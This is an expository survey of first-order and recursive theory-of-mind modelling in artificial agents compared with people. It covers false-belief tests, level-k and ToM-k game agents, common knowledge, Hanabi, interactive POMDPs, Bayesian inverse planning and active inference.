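# First-order and recursive belief modelling in artificial agents, compared with people

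## Background: beliefs about beliefs, and how the orders are counted

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and to use them to predict or choose actions. The term comes from a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Developmental psychologists later designed tests of it for children. Economists, working mostly separately, studied how far players in a game reason about each other's reasoning. Computer scientists have drawn on both fields to build programs that negotiate, drive or play games with people.

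Attributions of this kind can nest. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian walking fast and looking at a phone. The car's software has to judge whether the pedestrian is aware of the car. This is first-order reasoning, because it concerns what another agent believes about the world. If the pedestrian looks up, a further question is whether the pedestrian believes that the car has noticed them. This is second-order reasoning, because it concerns a belief about someone's mental state. Reasoning of the second order or deeper is called higher-order, or recursive, reasoning.

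Researchers number these orders in several incompatible ways. An agent with "second-order" theory of mind in one paper may do the same thing as a "first-order" agent in another, so comparing agents with people first requires a single way of counting.

### False-belief tests

The best-known test of first-order reasoning is the Sally–Anne test. An experimenter shows a child two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble was moved. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is.

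Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith ran this test on 61 children in 1985, adapting an earlier puppet story by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Of the 27 children without a diagnosis, 23 passed, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down syndrome, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children passed. Most children younger than four fail. The test depends on Sally being wrong, because if her belief were true, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble is, without considering what Sally believes.

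One change turns this into a second-order test. Suppose that Sally, after leaving, looks back through a window and sees Anne move the marble, and that Anne does not notice her. The experimenter now asks where Anne thinks Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Anne thinks Sally does not know about the move, even though Sally will look in the box. A child who tracks only the marble says "the box", and so does a child who also tracks Sally's belief about it. To answer correctly, the child must track Anne's belief about Sally's belief. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020), an experimental study of coordination, cites studies from 1985 and 1994 for the claim that children master second-order tests at around ages five to seven.

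Logicians write such stories compactly, using p for "the marble is in the box" and K_a(p) for "agent a knows p". In the first story, K_Anne(p) is true and K_Sally(p) is false. In the second, K_Sally(p) is true, but K_Anne(K_Sally(p)), "Anne knows that Sally knows that the marble is in the box", is false. Since nobody can know something false, a mistaken belief needs a separate symbol, B. Sally's mistaken belief in the first story is B_Sally(the marble is in the basket), and Anne's in the second is B_Anne(B_Sally(the marble is in the basket)).

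### Two recursions from the study of games

Players in a game reason to choose a move, rather than to answer a question as in a story test. Two families of models describe how they reason to that choice.

The older family comes from behavioural game theory, the branch of economics that fits models to how people really play. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the standard definition. A level-0 player has no beliefs about the other players and follows a fixed non-strategic rule. The modeller has to supply that rule, which fixes the starting action a(0). A player at any higher level k believes that the others are exactly one level below and chooses the best response to what they would do:

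a(k) = BR(a(k-1))

BR(x) is the action with the highest payoff against x. In rock-paper-scissors, if level 0 always plays rock, then level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again. An observer who sees a single rock therefore cannot tell a level-0 player from one who has reasoned three steps. In a related model, the cognitive hierarchy, a player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the level directly below.

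The other family comes from simulations at the University of Groningen. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, built agents that play repeated games against one another. The agents differ in the order of theory of mind they can use and in how fast they learn. A ToM-0 agent attributes no mental states to its opponent. It estimates the probability of each move she might make, based on her past moves, and plays the move with the highest expected score. In one example, the agent expects rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. With 1 point for a win and -1 for a loss, the expected score is 0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1 for rock, 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3 for paper and 0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2 for scissors, so the agent plays paper.

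A ToM-1 agent models its opponent as a ToM-0 agent. It keeps a second set of probabilities for the moves it thinks she expects it to play. Suppose these are 0.4 for rock, 0.5 for paper and 0.1 for scissors. The agent runs the same calculation from her side and finds that rock would earn her -0.4, paper 0.3 and scissors 0.1. It predicts that she will play paper, so its own first-order answer is scissors. She considers paper the agent's most likely move, but she would not counter it with scissors because rock, which beats scissors, is nearly as likely.

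A ToM-2 agent models an opponent who is modelling it. If the opponent has mostly played paper so far, the agent reasons that she will expect scissors and switch to rock, so it plays paper.

In general, then, a ToM-k agent models its partner as a ToM-(k-1) agent, much as a level-k player assumes a level-(k-1) opponent. But k is only the highest order at which a ToM-k agent can reason, whereas a level-k player always reasons at level k, and this difference matters when judging claims. *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, a later paper by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, explains that a ToM-k agent has k+1 hypotheses about its opponent, one for each order from zero to k, and learns from repeated play which of them predicts best. A ToM-2 agent that meets someone who plays rock every time will therefore end up acting like a ToM-0 agent. A level-2 player has a single belief about the opponent and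 does not revise it.

### One kind of reasoning, several numbers

The two families also start counting in different places, as the Mod game, a generalisation of rock-paper-scissors, illustrates. Each player picks a number from 1 to some maximum and scores a point for every other player whose number is exactly one lower. Picking 1 beats the maximum, so the numbers form a circle. If most players have been choosing 4, a ToM-0 agent expects more of the same and plays 5. A ToM-1 agent expects the others to reason that way, predicts 5 and plays 6. In a level-k model with 4 as the level-0 action, a level-1 player chooses 5 and a level-2 player chooses 6. A ToM-k agent thus corresponds to a level-(k+1) player. De Weerd and colleagues likewise say that one step of iterated reasoning corresponds approximately to zero-order theory of mind.

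The correspondence is only approximate because a level-1 player assumes the level-0 action in advance, whereas a ToM-0 agent learns what to expect. Its learning speed is a number between 0 and 1. At 1 it forgets everything except the last round, while at 0 it never updates and plays the same move forever, so it is effectively a level-1 player.

Story tests differ in whether they count the person or model answering the question. *HI-TOM* (2023), a set of Sally–Anne-like stories that Wu and colleagues wrote for testing language models, has questions at orders 0 to 4 and does not count the answerer. As worded in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), the order 0 question is "Where is the object?", order 1 asks where agent A thinks it is, and order 2 asks where A thinks B thinks it is. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*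 (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) does count the answerer. It defines the order as the number of mental states in the whole inference, so "I think you believe" is second-order.

Differences in how papers count orders explain some apparent disagreements about people. Street and colleagues write that children reach second-order inferences at four or five, while Bolander and colleagues give five to seven. The earlier figure is the age for the ordinary Sally–Anne test, which most authors call first-order. Street and colleagues also put the adult limit at "at least" five orders, while Bolander and colleagues write that adults reliably master four. These look like the same finding numbered differently. Street and colleagues equate HI-TOM's orders 0 to 4 with their own 2 to 5, but the first range has five orders and the second has four. HI-TOM's orders 1 to 4 match their 2 to 5, since its order-0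 questions are about facts of the world and have no counterpart among their theory-of-mind statements.

Other authors determine the order by counting K operators. In *EnactToM*, a benchmark of household tasks for teams of AI agents, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) list K_a(K_b(p)) as order 2 in a table but call the same formula first-order in the text. Papers also differ on where "higher-order" begins. De Weerd and colleagues use the term from the second order up, and *HI-TOM* uses it from the third.

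From here on, an order is the number of nested mental states that a reasoner attributes. The count starts with the other agent's mental state and excludes the reasoner's own thought about it. "She thinks the box is empty" is first-order, and "She thinks that I think the box is empty" is second-order. Higher-order means second-order or above. The table converts other counting schemes to this one.

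| What the agent works with | Order | ToM-k agent | Level-k player (roughly) | K operators, as tabulated by Juneja and colleagues | *HI-TOM* | Street and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule, no prediction | none | none | level 0 | 0 | none | none |
| "The marble is in the box", or "she usually plays paper" | 0 | ToM-0 | level 1 | 1 | 0 | not tested |
| "She thinks the marble is in the box" | 1 | ToM-1 | level 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
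| "She thinks that I think the marble is in the box" | 2 | ToM-2 | level 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| "She thinks that I think that she thinks the marble is in the box" | 3 | ToM-3 | level 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The table converts orders by their structure and does not measure their difficulty. Bolander and colleagues note that people follow a chain such as "Alice thinks that Bob thinks that Carol is contemplating an idea" fairly easily, because each step introduces a new person. They get lost sooner in "I think that you think that I think", because they have to keep track of several versions of the same two people. Two tests of the same order can therefore differ considerably in difficulty, and an agent that cooperates with one partner mostly faces the kind in which the same two people recur.

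### Shared and common knowledge

The loop between two partners has no natural end, and Bolander and colleagues use a story about two hikers to show why this matters. Agnes and Bertram are climbing a mountain by separate routes. They have agreed to sleep in the hut at the base if the weather turns bad, and otherwise to camp at the top. Each carries half of the camping equipment, so they must end up in the same place. On the way up, both see a thunderstorm approaching, but neither knows whether the other has seen it.

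The letter p stands for "a thunderstorm is approaching". Both hikers know p, so it is shared knowledge of depth one, written E(p) for "everybody knows p". Depth two is E(E(p)), "everybody knows that everybody knows p", and depth n, written E^n(p), repeats "everybody knows that" n times. The statement p is common knowledge when E^n(p) holds for every n. Depth counts K operators, so depth two includes K_Agnes(K_Bertram(p)), "Agnes knows that Bertram knows p", which is first-order reasoning on Agnes's part.

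Bertram texts Agnes about the storm and proposes meeting at the base. The network is unreliable, so he asks her to confirm. When her confirmation arrives, they have shared knowledge of depth two, because she knows from his message that he knows, and he knows from her reply that she knows. For depth three, Bertram must also know that Agnes knows that he knows, which he does because she has confirmed receiving his message. Agnes must also know that Bertram knows that she knows, but she can't tell whether her confirmation reached him. She can ask him to confirm that it did. If she receives his reply, she will know, but he won't know whether that reply reached her.

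No number of delivered messages is enough for each hiker to head for the base certain of finding the other there. Suppose some number were enough, and let n be the smallest such number. Whoever sends message n cannot tell whether it has arrived. For all the sender knows, only n-1 messages got through, which is too few by the definition of n. The sender therefore cannot regard the base as safe and goes to the top, which contradicts the assumption that n messages guarantee a meeting at the base.

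The difficulty remains even if the hikers don't need a guarantee and would accept a small risk. The economist Ariel Rubinstein found this in 1989 using a version of the problem called the electronic mail game. However many messages get through, two rational players both go to the top in the storm, and both do worse than they would at the base. Suppose each message fails with a small probability e, and every message that arrives triggers a reply. If a hiker has sent a message and heard nothing back, either the message was lost, with probability e, or it arrived and the reply was lost, with probability (1-e) × e. The first is always more likely, so the chance that the last message never arrived is above one half, however reliable the network is. If a hiker loses more from a failed meeting than he gains from a successful one, going to the base is not worth the risk, and the same reasoning applies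 at every stage of the exchange.

Rubinstein's analysis was purely theoretical. In experiments by Bolander and colleagues, the 802 participants tended to do the opposite of what it predicted, trying to coordinate even at the shallowest depths of shared knowledge, despite heavy penalties for failure.

In ordinary life people get common knowledge in other ways. If Agnes and Bertram had been standing together when the thunder started, each would have seen the other notice it, and they would have needed no messages. Eye contact and public announcements work in the same way. Dafoe and colleagues consider the infinite definition probably too strong for humans and list some looser ones. Each step might require only a confident belief, say above 90%, instead of knowledge, or two or three levels might be enough in practice. An artificial agent with a fixed order of theory of mind cannot represent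 an infinite stack of beliefs. De Weerd and colleagues met this problem in their simulations. They could not assume that the rules of the game were common knowledge among agents unable to represent each other's minds, so they assumed instead that no agent has beliefs that conflict with common knowledge of the rules.

### The rules of Hanabi

Much of the work on cooperating agents uses the card game Hanabi, which Nolan Bard, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2020 as a challenge for AI research. Two to five players play as one team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in each colour. The team builds one pile per colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for every card it places, so the maximum score is 25.

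The players hold their cards facing outwards. Each of them sees every hand except their own. On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a number and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it. This costs one of eight hint tokens, which the team shares.
- **Discard a card.** This recovers a token, and the player draws a replacement.
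- **Play a card.** If it is the next card for its colour, it joins the pile, and a completed pile earns back a token. If it does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives. The player then draws a replacement.

Losing the third life ends the game, and researchers usually score such a game as zero. Otherwise play stops when all the piles are complete, or one round after the deck runs out. The rules allow no other communication.

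Eight tokens are too few to describe every card, so good players read more into a hint than its literal content. Suppose Agnes tells Bertram that one of his cards is a 1. He does not know its colour, and some of the piles already have their 1. He may reason that Agnes can see the colour and would be unlikely to use a token on a useless card, so she must want him to play it. This is first-order reasoning about her knowledge and her goal. Before giving the hint, Agnes has to judge whether he will understand it that way, which is second-order reasoning about what he will think she intends. If there is a third player, Bertram's hand is common knowledge between Agnes and the third player, who both see the cards and see each other looking at them.

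Two Hanabi players can also get the same result without reasoning about each other's beliefs. They can follow a convention, an arbitrary but shared rule for what a signal means, such as "always play a 1 that your partner points out". A high score in Hanabi could therefore come from deep reasoning about beliefs or from none.

### Why cooperative AI took up recursive beliefs

Dafoe and colleagues divide the abilities that cooperation requires into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Under understanding, they first discuss predicting another agent's behaviour and learning its preferences, which they group as "first-order understanding". They give recursive beliefs a separate section because partners respond to each other. What one should do depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other expects. In a stable arrangement, their actions and expectations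 have to be consistent.

They point to money and revolutions as examples that depend on high-order beliefs. People join an uprising when they expect others to join, and those others are deciding the same way. In 2020 they had less to cite from AI, only some work on negotiation and the belief that recursive reasoning would be important in games like Hanabi. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, cites a stronger claim from work on people working with AI systems, that a one-way, first-order model, such as a person's mental model of an AI agent, is not enough and at least second-order models are necessary.

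Dafoe and colleagues were more guarded, and warned that skill at recursive reasoning can sometimes undermine cooperation. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same pair plays many rounds, cooperation can survive because a player who defects now risks retaliation later. But if both know which round is last, both defect in it, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. A player who knows that the other knows this expects defection in the last round whatever happens earlier, and so has no reason to cooperate in the round before. Each further step back requires one more "knows that the other knows". If the players have mutual knowledge of the game's length to an order at least as great as the number of rounds, the argument reaches the first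 round and they defect immediately. If the order is lower, the argument stops partway, and they can still cooperate in the early rounds.

Some evidence for the warning comes from experiments in which people decide how much to pay into a common pot. Participants who have to choose quickly may contribute more than those with time to think. This supports the warning only loosely, because time pressure limits all kinds of deliberation, including calculating one's own gain.

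The Prisoner's Dilemma also differs from the games in which researchers usually test cooperative agents. In Hanabi the team shares one score and no player gains by defecting, so this danger disappears. But an agent that credits its partner with more depth than the partner has will misread simple moves as clever ones, and the hikers example shows that two partners with identical interests can still reason themselves out of the better outcome. The evidence on whether deeper reasoning helps coordination was already divided in 2020. Bolander and colleagues cite one experiment suggesting that higher-order reasoning improves coordination, and two studies suggesting that coordination favours the lower orders.

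## Writing an agent that reasons about beliefs to a fixed order

A designer can give an agent a definite order of theory of mind by writing the recursion into its program. The program contains a model of the partner, and that model can contain a model of the agent. The order is then certain, whereas researchers have to infer the order of a trained agent or a language model from its behaviour. But the designer has to specify, before the agent meets anyone, what the partner wants, how reliably she pursues it and how someone who takes no account of other minds acts.

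### Interactive POMDPs

The most general of these methods extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single agent acting under uncertainty. A POMDP has a set S of possible world states, a set of actions, and a reward for each action in each state. A function T gives the probability that an action turns one state into another, and a function O gives the probability of each observation. The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a probability for every state. These probabilities are its belief, and it uses them to pick the action with the highest expected reward over the steps ahead.

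The usual example is the tiger game. One of two doors hides a tiger, and the other hides a prize. Opening the tiger's door gives the agent a reward of -100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can also listen, for a reward of -1, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. With one step left, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. At exactly 90%, the expected reward for opening the other door is 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 100 = -1, the same as for listening.

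Now let a second agent stand in front of the same doors. Whenever either agent opens one, the tiger moves to a random door and all earlier growls become worthless. Each agent also listens for the creak of the other opening a door, with 90% accuracy. A plain POMDP can represent the second agent only as noise, meaning a fixed chance on every turn that the tiger moves. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, which first appeared in 2005, put the other agent inside the state instead. In their interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, the states for agent i are

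IS_i = S × M_j

so each one pairs a state of the world with a model of agent j. Some models are crude, such as a rule that j picks every action with equal probability. Others, which they call intentional, give j its own belief, payoffs and senses, and assume that j chooses the best action given these. The belief inside such a model can cover models of i, which can contain further models of j. To stop the regress, the designer fixes a level and builds upwards from the bottom:

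- Level 0: IS_i,0 = S. The agent has beliefs about the world only and treats j as noise.
- Level 1: IS_i,1 = S × (level-0 models of j).
- Level 2: IS_i,2 = S × (level-1 models of j), and so on.

A level-1 agent reasons about what j believes about the world, and a level-2 agent reasons about what j believes about i's beliefs, so the level equals the order of theory of mind.

After each step, agent i computes a new probability for every pair of a world state s' and a model m' of j:

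b'(s', m') = β × Σ b(s, m) × Pr(a_j | m) × T(s' | s, a_i, a_j) × O_i(o_i | s', a_i, a_j) × O_j(o_j | s', a_i, a_j) × F(m' | m, a_j, o_j)

The sum runs over every earlier state s and model m, every action a_j that j might have taken, and every observation o_j it might have made. The old belief b weights each pair of s and m. To find Pr(a_j | m), agent i solves j's decision problem from j's side, then divides the probability equally among j's best actions and gives the others zero. T is the probability of moving from s to the new state, and O_i is the probability of i's latest observation in that new state. The last two factors account for how j's model changes. O_j gives the probability of each observation j might have made, and F is 1 if that observation would have turned model m into m', and 0 otherwise. The constant β makes the results add up to 1. If m contains a model of i, agent i works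 out F by running the same formula from j's side one level down, and so on until level 0, where the calculation is an ordinary POMDP update.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi trace one such update for a level-1 agent. Agent i has no idea where the tiger is and knows that j has no idea either. Agent i solves j's problem and finds that j will listen, then assign a probability of either 0.85 or 0.15 to the tiger being behind the left door. Agent i also listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak.

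| Where the tiger is | Probability j now gives to "left" | i's belief before counting its own growl | i's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Adding the first two rows gives a 0.85 probability that the tiger is on the left, the same as an agent listening alone would reach. Adding the first and third gives a probability of about 0.75 that j also thinks the tiger is more likely on the left, which that agent would not have worked out. If j does think so, one more growl from the left would raise j's probability for that side to 0.97, and j might then open a door and reset the game.

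Tracking j's belief also sharpens i's predictions. Suppose i starts out knowing nothing about j's belief, so it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With one step left, j opens a door only if its belief is below 0.1 or above 0.9, so i expects j to open each door with probability 0.1 and to listen with probability 0.8. The plain POMDP agent treats j's actions as noise and never updates these probabilities. The I-POMDP agent updates them, and after one round of a three-step game it expects j to listen with probability 0.97. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculated that the I-POMDP agent can expect a higher payoff than the plain agent in games of two or three steps, and the same payoff in games of one. The calculation assumes that i's model of j is correct.

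In this example i knows everything about j except its belief. Suppose instead that j is bolder than i assumes, and opens a door after a single growl. After the first round i expects j to listen again, because the j in its model would not open a door with a belief of 0.85 or 0.15. But j does open a door, the tiger moves, and i hears a creak and a second growl from the left. Because i is certain that j listened, it dismisses the creak as one of the false alarms that occur in 10% of quiet rounds. It then combines the two growls and arrives at a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is behind the left door. The correct probability is 0.85, because the first growl came before the tiger moved. Opening the right door therefore seems to be worth 0.97 × 10 - 0.03 × 100 = 6.7 on average, but is really worth 0.85 × 10 - 0.15 × 100 = -6.5.

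The designer can guard against this by including bolder versions of j among the candidate models. A partner who reasons more deeply than the agent is harder to guard against, because an agent of level l only has candidate models below level l. Raising l lets the agent model deeper reasoners, but still only those below its new level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that an agent with no such limit would have to model the other agent's modelling of itself, and they compare this self-reference to the halting problem, which no general algorithm can solve.

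### The cost of nesting

Adding candidate models or levels increases computing time. Suppose the agent considers ten models of its partner at each level. A level-1 agent has to solve ten POMDPs, one for each level-0 model. A level-2 agent considers ten level-1 models, each of which considers ten level-0 models, so there are 100 POMDPs at the bottom. A level-3 agent has 1,000. With M models per level, the number of POMDPs for a level-l agent grows in proportion to M^l. A second partner increases the computation further, because ten candidates for each of two partners give 100 combinations.

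Each of those POMDPs is also hard to solve. Even with a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for it. With unlimited steps, no algorithm can solve every case. Ten models is also a modest number. In the tiger game, j's level-0 belief can be any probability between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many level-0 models of j. A level-1 belief is a curve over that range for each door, and a level-2 belief is a distribution over such curves.

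Programs therefore use approximations. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) builds on particle filters, which replace a full belief with a collection of sample guesses. In the one-player tiger game, half the samples start with the tiger on the left and half with it on the right. After a growl from the left, the program gives each left sample a weight of 0.85 and each right sample a weight of 0.15. It then draws a new collection in proportion to the weights, so about 85% of the new samples have the tiger on the left. In the interactive version, each sample must also include a guess about the other agent's model.

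Particle methods shrink the agent's belief, but *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) notes that they leave the agent with as many possible sequences of future observations to plan for as before. The main method for reducing the number of sequences produces beliefs whose size grows exponentially with the number of steps the other agent looks ahead.

Another way to save effort is to add a level only when it seems worthwhile. In an example from *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), an observer works out that Sam wrongly believes a bag contains chocolate. The observer's program stops at one level because a second would raise its confidence by less than a fixed amount, κ. The designer chooses κ instead of a depth, and if κ is too high, the program will stop at one level even when a second matters.

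### ToM-k agents

De Weerd and colleagues keep the cost down by giving the agent a single guess about the partner at each order, where an I-POMDP spreads its belief over many candidates. Their ToM-1 agent goes through the same steps in every round of a game:

1. It starts with the two sets of probabilities described earlier: b0 for the partner's next move, and b1 for the move she expects from it, which it builds up from its own past moves.
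2. It works out her best reply to b1 and treats that reply as its prediction.
3. It combines b0 with the prediction, using a number c between 0 and 1 that measures its confidence in first-order reasoning.
4. It plays the best reply to the combined belief.

To combine the two, the agent multiplies every probability in b0 by (1 - c) and then adds c to the probability of the predicted move.

In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, b0 was 0.5 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.2 for scissors, and the best reply was paper. If the agent has been playing mostly rock, b1 might be 0.6 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.1 for scissors. For the opponent, rock is then worth -0.3 + 0.1 = -0.2, paper 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5 and scissors 0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3. Her best choice is paper, so the agent's first-order reply is scissors. The agent's confidence determines whether it plays paper or scissors.

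| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about her move, c = 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Agent's expected score, c = 0.8 | -0.82 | 0.06 | **0.76** |
| Belief about her move, c = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Agent's expected score, c = 0.2 | -0.28 | **0.24** | 0.04 |

At high confidence the agent plays scissors. At low confidence it plays paper, even though paper is still her most likely move, because rock is almost as likely and would beat scissors. The agent switches between the two at c = 1/3.

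Once both moves are visible, the agent revises its confidence:

- if the prediction was wrong, c becomes (1 - λ) × c
- if the prediction was right, c becomes (1 - λ) × c + λ

Here λ is the agent's learning speed. Confidence starts at zero with a new opponent. Suppose confidence c is 0.2, λ is 0.5 and the opponent does play paper. Confidence rises to 0.6. If she had played rock, it would have dropped to 0.1. The beliefs shift by the same rule. Her paper moves b0 to 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10, and the agent's own paper moves b1 to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. In the next round the agent predicts that she will answer its paper with scissors, so it plays rock. A ToM-0 agent with the same memory of her moves would expect paper again and play scissors.

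A ToM-2 agent has a third belief and a second confidence value. To predict a ToM-1 opponent, it needs a value for the opponent's confidence in her own first-order reasoning. De Weerd and colleagues set this to 0.8, though any value above 0.5 gave much the same results in their simulations. To avoid overestimating how deeply the opponent reasons, they let the agent's confidence in an order rise only when that order predicts correctly and every lower order, from the first up, has failed to. Written out in full, a ToM-k agent's choice takes 2^k best-reply calculations, so a ToM-3 agent needs eight, whereas the level-3 agent above had 1,000 planning problems to solve. In exchange, the ToM-k agent does not represent how uncertain it should be about the opponent's beliefs.

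The designer of a ToM-k agent has to supply the opponent's payoffs, but not a level-0 rule, which the agent learns from past moves. Because the agent predicts a single move, a small error in those payoffs can change the prediction completely. The agent also assumes that the opponent learns at its own speed. This assumption did little harm in rock-paper-scissors but mattered more in Limited Bidding, where players spend five numbered tokens over five rounds and a ToM-1 agent did especially well when the two speeds matched. Predictions can also fail when two replies are equally good. In a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors, two different moves beat each move. An opponent who remembers only the last round picks between those two at random, so an agent that expects a single best reply is wrong half the time.

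The same design works for games in which players can gain together, but it needs more assumptions. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) had agents trade coloured chips that they needed to cross a board. The model relied on three assumptions that a designer could not count on with human partners: every agent could see the others' goals and chips, no agent made mistakes, and no agent considered that another might.

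*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) applied the confidence update to the Stag Hunt. The agent now holds beliefs about whether its partner is following a cooperative strategy, rather than about her individual moves. In one version of the game, two hunters who go after a stag together earn 40 each, and two who trap hares earn 20 each. If they split up, the stag hunter gets nothing and the other gets 30. If the partner believes the agent will hunt stag with probability p, she can expect to earn 40p from hunting stag and 30p + 20(1 - p) from trapping hares, so she should hunt stag when p is above 2/3. Near that threshold, a small error in the agent's estimate of her p can reverse its prediction, from hare at 0.65 to stag at 0.70.

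Nguyen and colleagues designed their agents to lose utility from guilt when they let a partner down, but to predict a partner's choices as if the partner cared only about its own catch. When two of these agents meet, each is therefore wrong about the other's payoffs and may expect its partner to hunt a hare when guilt will make that partner hunt the stag.

### Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

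Often the designer does not know what the partner wants. Bayesian inverse planning lets the agent work it out from what she does. The agent asks how likely each combination of goals and beliefs would have made the action it saw, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(goals, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | goals, beliefs) × P(goals, beliefs)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". An I-POMDP makes the same inference when it updates its beliefs, giving more weight to models of j that fit the evidence. But the update gives zero probability to anything except a best action, so if the agent could see j's moves, a single mistake by j would permanently rule out the true model. Inverse planning usually assumes that people are only roughly rational, so they are more likely to choose better options but can still choose worse ones. According to Cuzzolin, Bayesian methods are the mainstream way of handling uncertainty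 in theory of mind.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) has an example written in memo, a programming language for placing one agent's reasoning inside another's. Zoe runs into Ali at a bar and wonders where he works. She assumes he picks a bar with probability proportional to exp(quality - distance from work). Suppose there are two equally good bars, one 1 unit from City Hall and 3 from the hospital, and the other 1 unit from the hospital and 3 from City Hall. If Ali works at City Hall, he goes to the bar near City Hall with probability e^-1 / (e^-1 + e^-3) = 0.88. If Zoe thought the two workplaces equally likely beforehand, meeting him at that bar makes her 88% sure he works at City Hall.

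If Zoe wants to meet Ali again the next day, she can use what she has just inferred about his job to predict where he will go. She expects him at the same bar with probability 0.79. She is only roughly rational, but the memo program sets the value of a meeting at 10, which is high enough that she goes back there with a probability above 99%. Her reasoning about what Ali wants is first-order, while predicting her choice requires second-order reasoning, because the program must attribute to her a belief about his wishes.

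The designer has to supply the partner's possible goals, how likely each is beforehand, and a noise level, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the choice rule is exp(β × (quality - distance)), where a higher β means a more consistent chooser. If Ali's true β is 0.5, one meeting should make Zoe 73% sure that he works at City Hall. If she wrongly assumes a β of 3, she becomes 99.8% sure and will need a lot of contrary evidence to change her mind. If she assumes a β that is too low, she learns too little from each meeting.

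A wrong idea of what the partner likes causes similar errors. If β is 1 again and Ali finds the City Hall bar better by 2 units, which Zoe doesn't know, he would go there half the time even if he worked at the hospital. The meeting then justifies only 66% confidence, but Zoe has 88% because she mistakes his taste for a fact about his job. An agent that watches a person reach for something can likewise mistake a preference for a belief about where things are.

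Two recent projects in Cuzzolin's survey reduce what the designer has to write by hand. One uses language models for inverse planning about a person doing tasks at home. The other, BELIEFS, infers the partner's level-0 strategy from her behaviour. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of someone who switches between strategies that an observer cannot see directly.

### Active inference and shared belief spaces

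In active inference, which comes from neuroscience, agents choose plans with low expected free energy. This quantity is lower when a plan is likely to bring about preferred outcomes and reduce uncertainty. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) gives such an agent two sets of beliefs, its own and those it attributes to the other agent. To plan, the agent first predicts the other's likely actions from the beliefs it attributes to it. It then considers its own options for each of those actions, predicts what each agent would observe, and repeats the process for the next time step. It discards unlikely branches to reduce computation.

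The tests used a grid of nine squares. In one task, two agents in opposite corners had to swap places, and the shortest route for both ran through the centre. Without theory of mind, they collided there and got stuck, but when one agent had it, that agent predicted the other's move and went around. In the other task, both agents knew of the same apple, and the agent with theory of mind left it to its partner and found another.

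These demonstrations are small, and the partner in them did not model anybody, just as the agent's model assumed. If both agents had been first-order, each might have expected the other to take the centre, and both would have gone the long way round. The designer also has to supply the partner's preferences and picture of how the world works.

Some designers prefer to avoid nested models. *The Observer-Situation Lattice* (2026) stores beliefs in a single structure with a place for each combination of an observer and a situation, which is meant to prevent a rapid growth in the number of models. The system passes the Sally–Anne test and a test of nested beliefs, but its developers chose the places and filled in the beliefs for each story themselves. These results show that the structure can be used to store a second-order belief and reason from it, which is easier than inferring such a belief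 from someone's behaviour.

Tasha Kim's Geometric Belief Spaces (in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues) represents each agent's beliefs as a point in one shared space. Agents with similar beliefs lie close together, and each update moves an agent's point towards its neighbours and the agent's own observations. In Kim's tests with 5 to 40 agents, update time grew roughly as n^0.95, where n is the number of agents, compared with n^1.80 for a recursive method in which each agent models what a second agent believes about a third. Doubling the number of agents therefore multiplies the update time by about 1.9 with the shared space and about 3.5 with recursion.

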